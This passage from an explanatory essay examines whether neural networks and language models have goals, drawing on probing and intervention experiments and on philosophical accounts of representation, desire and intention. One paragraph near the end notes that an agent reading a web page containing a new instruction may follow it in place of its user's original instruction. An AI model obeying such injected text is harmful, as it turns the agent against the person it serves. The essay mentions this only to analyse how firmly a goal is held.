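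Replacing the activations for the grid's entire text in every layer is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so we would expect the model to make a different move. The model may therefore not use the decoded maps and plans, just as a thermostat doesn't use its display, or it may use them but store them in so many places that changing one layer has no effect. The paper favours the second explanation but acknowledges that it has not established a causal link.

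Other researchers have changed language models' activations with clearer effects. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments that inserted representations of known concepts into models' activations. The models sometimes detected and correctly named the inserted concept, but a model can name a concept without having it as a goal.

Even a successful intervention on the decoded map would not have identified the model's goal, because the map encodes where the goal square is, and a model instructed to avoid that square would need the same information. A better experiment would keep the grid the same, change the instruction from "reach" to "avoid", and look for the activations that differ. If swapping only those activations made the model avoid the square wherever it was, they would be a good candidate for the goal.

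### When a probe finds nothing

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks required separating two clouds of points, but the clouds differed between tasks. The researchers then trained probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Simple and complex probes both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, because very different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

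The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The networks only classified points, which no more involves pursuing a goal than AlexNet's classification of images does. The probes also took weights as input, whereas most probes take activations. Reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. A probe that learns what a particular position in the list means will therefore perform poorly, even if every network contains the same mechanism.

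The weights must also contain more information than the probes found. Anyone with a network's weights can run it on points from both tasks and, unless the two tasks have the same solution, can usually tell from its mistakes which one it learned. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the failure could be due to the kind of probe, though they think there is a deeper reason. A failed probe is evidence against a goal only if the same method finds goals in systems known to have them. For example, failing to find a dial on an electronic thermostat doesn't show that it has no setting.

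The experiment is only part of their case that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They also argue from Dennett's view that rival interpretations of a system can be equally good if each predicts well. On that view, a score for goal-directedness would measure how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself. This is a fair objection to researchers who rely on Dennett and then claim to have discovered a network's real goal. It has less force against someone who thinks a goal is an internal state, because that person never accepted that predictive success is all there is to having a goal.

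Another of their arguments concerns systems that interact. If two mice are competing for a piece of cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated that. Measures that compare a mouse's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, become impractical because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. But Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure a goal is not evidence that there is none, so each mouse may still want the cheese even if the best way to get it is too hard to calculate.

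Rajcic and Søgaard's evidence from biology challenges the search for internal goals more directly. They cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that cells in mice's brains track how far the animal has progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it, so researchers who look for a state that specifies the goal may be looking for the wrong thing. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic multi-agent simulations. However, a state that tracks progress could still govern behaviour, and researchers could test this by changing it. If a mouse stopped when they changed the state to register the task as complete, that state would at least help to determine when the mouse stops.

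### Representations, intentions and behaviour

Philosophers also disagree about how much findings about a language model's internals can show. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They draw on five conditions from theories of mental representation: internal states must carry information, cause the system's behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection such as training. They think the evidence supports all five.

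They are more cautious about desires, because nearly every theory of desire also requires dispositions to act. A model's outputs would have to be stable enough that the pursuit of a goal best explains them. They find models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive. By this standard, Othello-GPT, which was not trained to win, could represent the board very accurately without wanting to win.

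In "Intention-like representations in language models?", Iwan Williams looks for something closer to a goal. He asks whether models have states that resemble intentions, as distinct from beliefs (AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*). He considers two candidates (Friedman and Duede, 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*).

One candidate is the function vector. A model given a few examples, such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", followed by "fast", will probably answer "slow". Researchers can average the activity of the parts of the model that matter most for this task, and the resulting vector makes the model perform it. The other candidate is a set of features that affect which word the model produces. For example, when a model writes a rhyming couplet, a feature for the final word can become active well before the model reaches that word, and influence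 the words leading up to it.

Williams finds that both candidates seem to have the function of bringing about what they represent. Both can also be abstract and can concern words at least ten places ahead. He is less sure that they involve commitment, because a model that has settled on "hat" as its rhyme often writes a line that would also suit "cat", and "cat" has some influence on it. He concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

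By the four-condition definition, the planned rhyme is a better candidate for a goal than the function vector. A function vector determines what operation the model performs, but the model can perform it without comparing anything with a target. The planned word specifies an outcome, and it would count as a goal if the model selected the intervening words by how well they led up to it, and not merely because the feature made certain words more likely.

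Friedman and Duede think that Williams's doubt about commitment may be misplaced. People who commit to a plan often choose a version of it that leaves a good alternative open, so a model that keeps "cat" available may be doing the same. They argue that researchers can't settle this from internal activity in a single task and need to see how the model behaves in many different situations. More generally, they object that probes are too coarse to distinguish similar mental states. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. We can tell acceptance from belief by changing the circumstances, since a lawyer who only accepts the client's innocence will stop acting on it after the trial, but a probe for "innocent" might give the same result for both.

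They borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would discover flight, or even that feathers might be useful for it. Researchers should observe the behaviour before looking for the mechanisms that produce it.

The experiments in mazes and grids support this advice. During the maze network's training, heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner led to nearly the same place. Researchers moved the cheese and found that the network had both tendencies, which gave them their first reason to look for two mechanisms. Collecting the key seemed to be only a means to an end until researchers removed the door. The interventions also depended on behaviour, because their results were changes in the network's actions.

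Friedman and Duede, whose main concern is practical, suggest that scientists can answer many pressing questions about language models without deciding whether the models have mental states. In one study they describe, models' stated opinions and choices both shifted after the models read documents or took part in debates. Anyone deploying a model would want to know this, whatever the explanation. But someone who wants to know whether a system has a goal can observe its behaviour in varied circumstances to narrow down what the goal could be, and intervene on its internal states to find out whether a particular one is responsible.

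### Goals that arrive in a prompt

The language model in the grid got its goal from its prompt, the text that a user or another program gives it. At each step, the prompt contained the current grid and the objective, which was to reach the goal square in as few moves as possible. If someone had changed the objective between steps, the model would probably have headed somewhere else.

The model could still have had a goal, even if that goal was easy to replace. Someone can turn a thermostat's dial at any moment, and an employee who gets new instructions every morning still has a goal until the next morning. How long a goal lasts is a separate question from whether the system has it now.

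Whether the prompt is part of the system matters more. Friedman and Duede treat prompts, and any earlier conversation the model can draw on, as part of its environment. On that view, the model in the grid resembles the car that receives one turn at a time from a company's computer. The model's weights let it follow many instructions but don't contain this one, and the goal belongs to the larger system of the model and the program that keeps sending the prompt.

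For a language-model agent, the larger system is usually the more sensible choice. People who say an agent is booking a flight or fixing a program normally mean the model together with the software that stores its instructions, passes on its commands and returns the results. In that system, the instruction meets the independence and redirection conditions. Many instructions, such as "reach the goal square", also specify when to stop. The comparison condition is the hardest to check, because it depends on whether the model compares its situation with the instruction or merely produces the moves that usually follow such text.

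An instruction in a prompt is still less secure than the setting on a thermostat. The temperature of a room can't change the thermostat's setting, but a language model receives both its goals and its information as text. If an agent reads a web page that contains a new instruction, it may follow that instead of the original. The original instruction is therefore independent of most inputs but not all, and how firmly the system's goal is fixed depends on how well the model distinguishes its user's instructions from everything else it reads.

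The prompt may not contain all of a system's goals either. The model in the grid collected a useless key without being instructed to, and the maze network headed for the corner without any prompt. These tendencies came from training and may be habits rather than goals. If some are goals, researchers will have to look for them in the model's behaviour and activations, because the prompt will not contain them.
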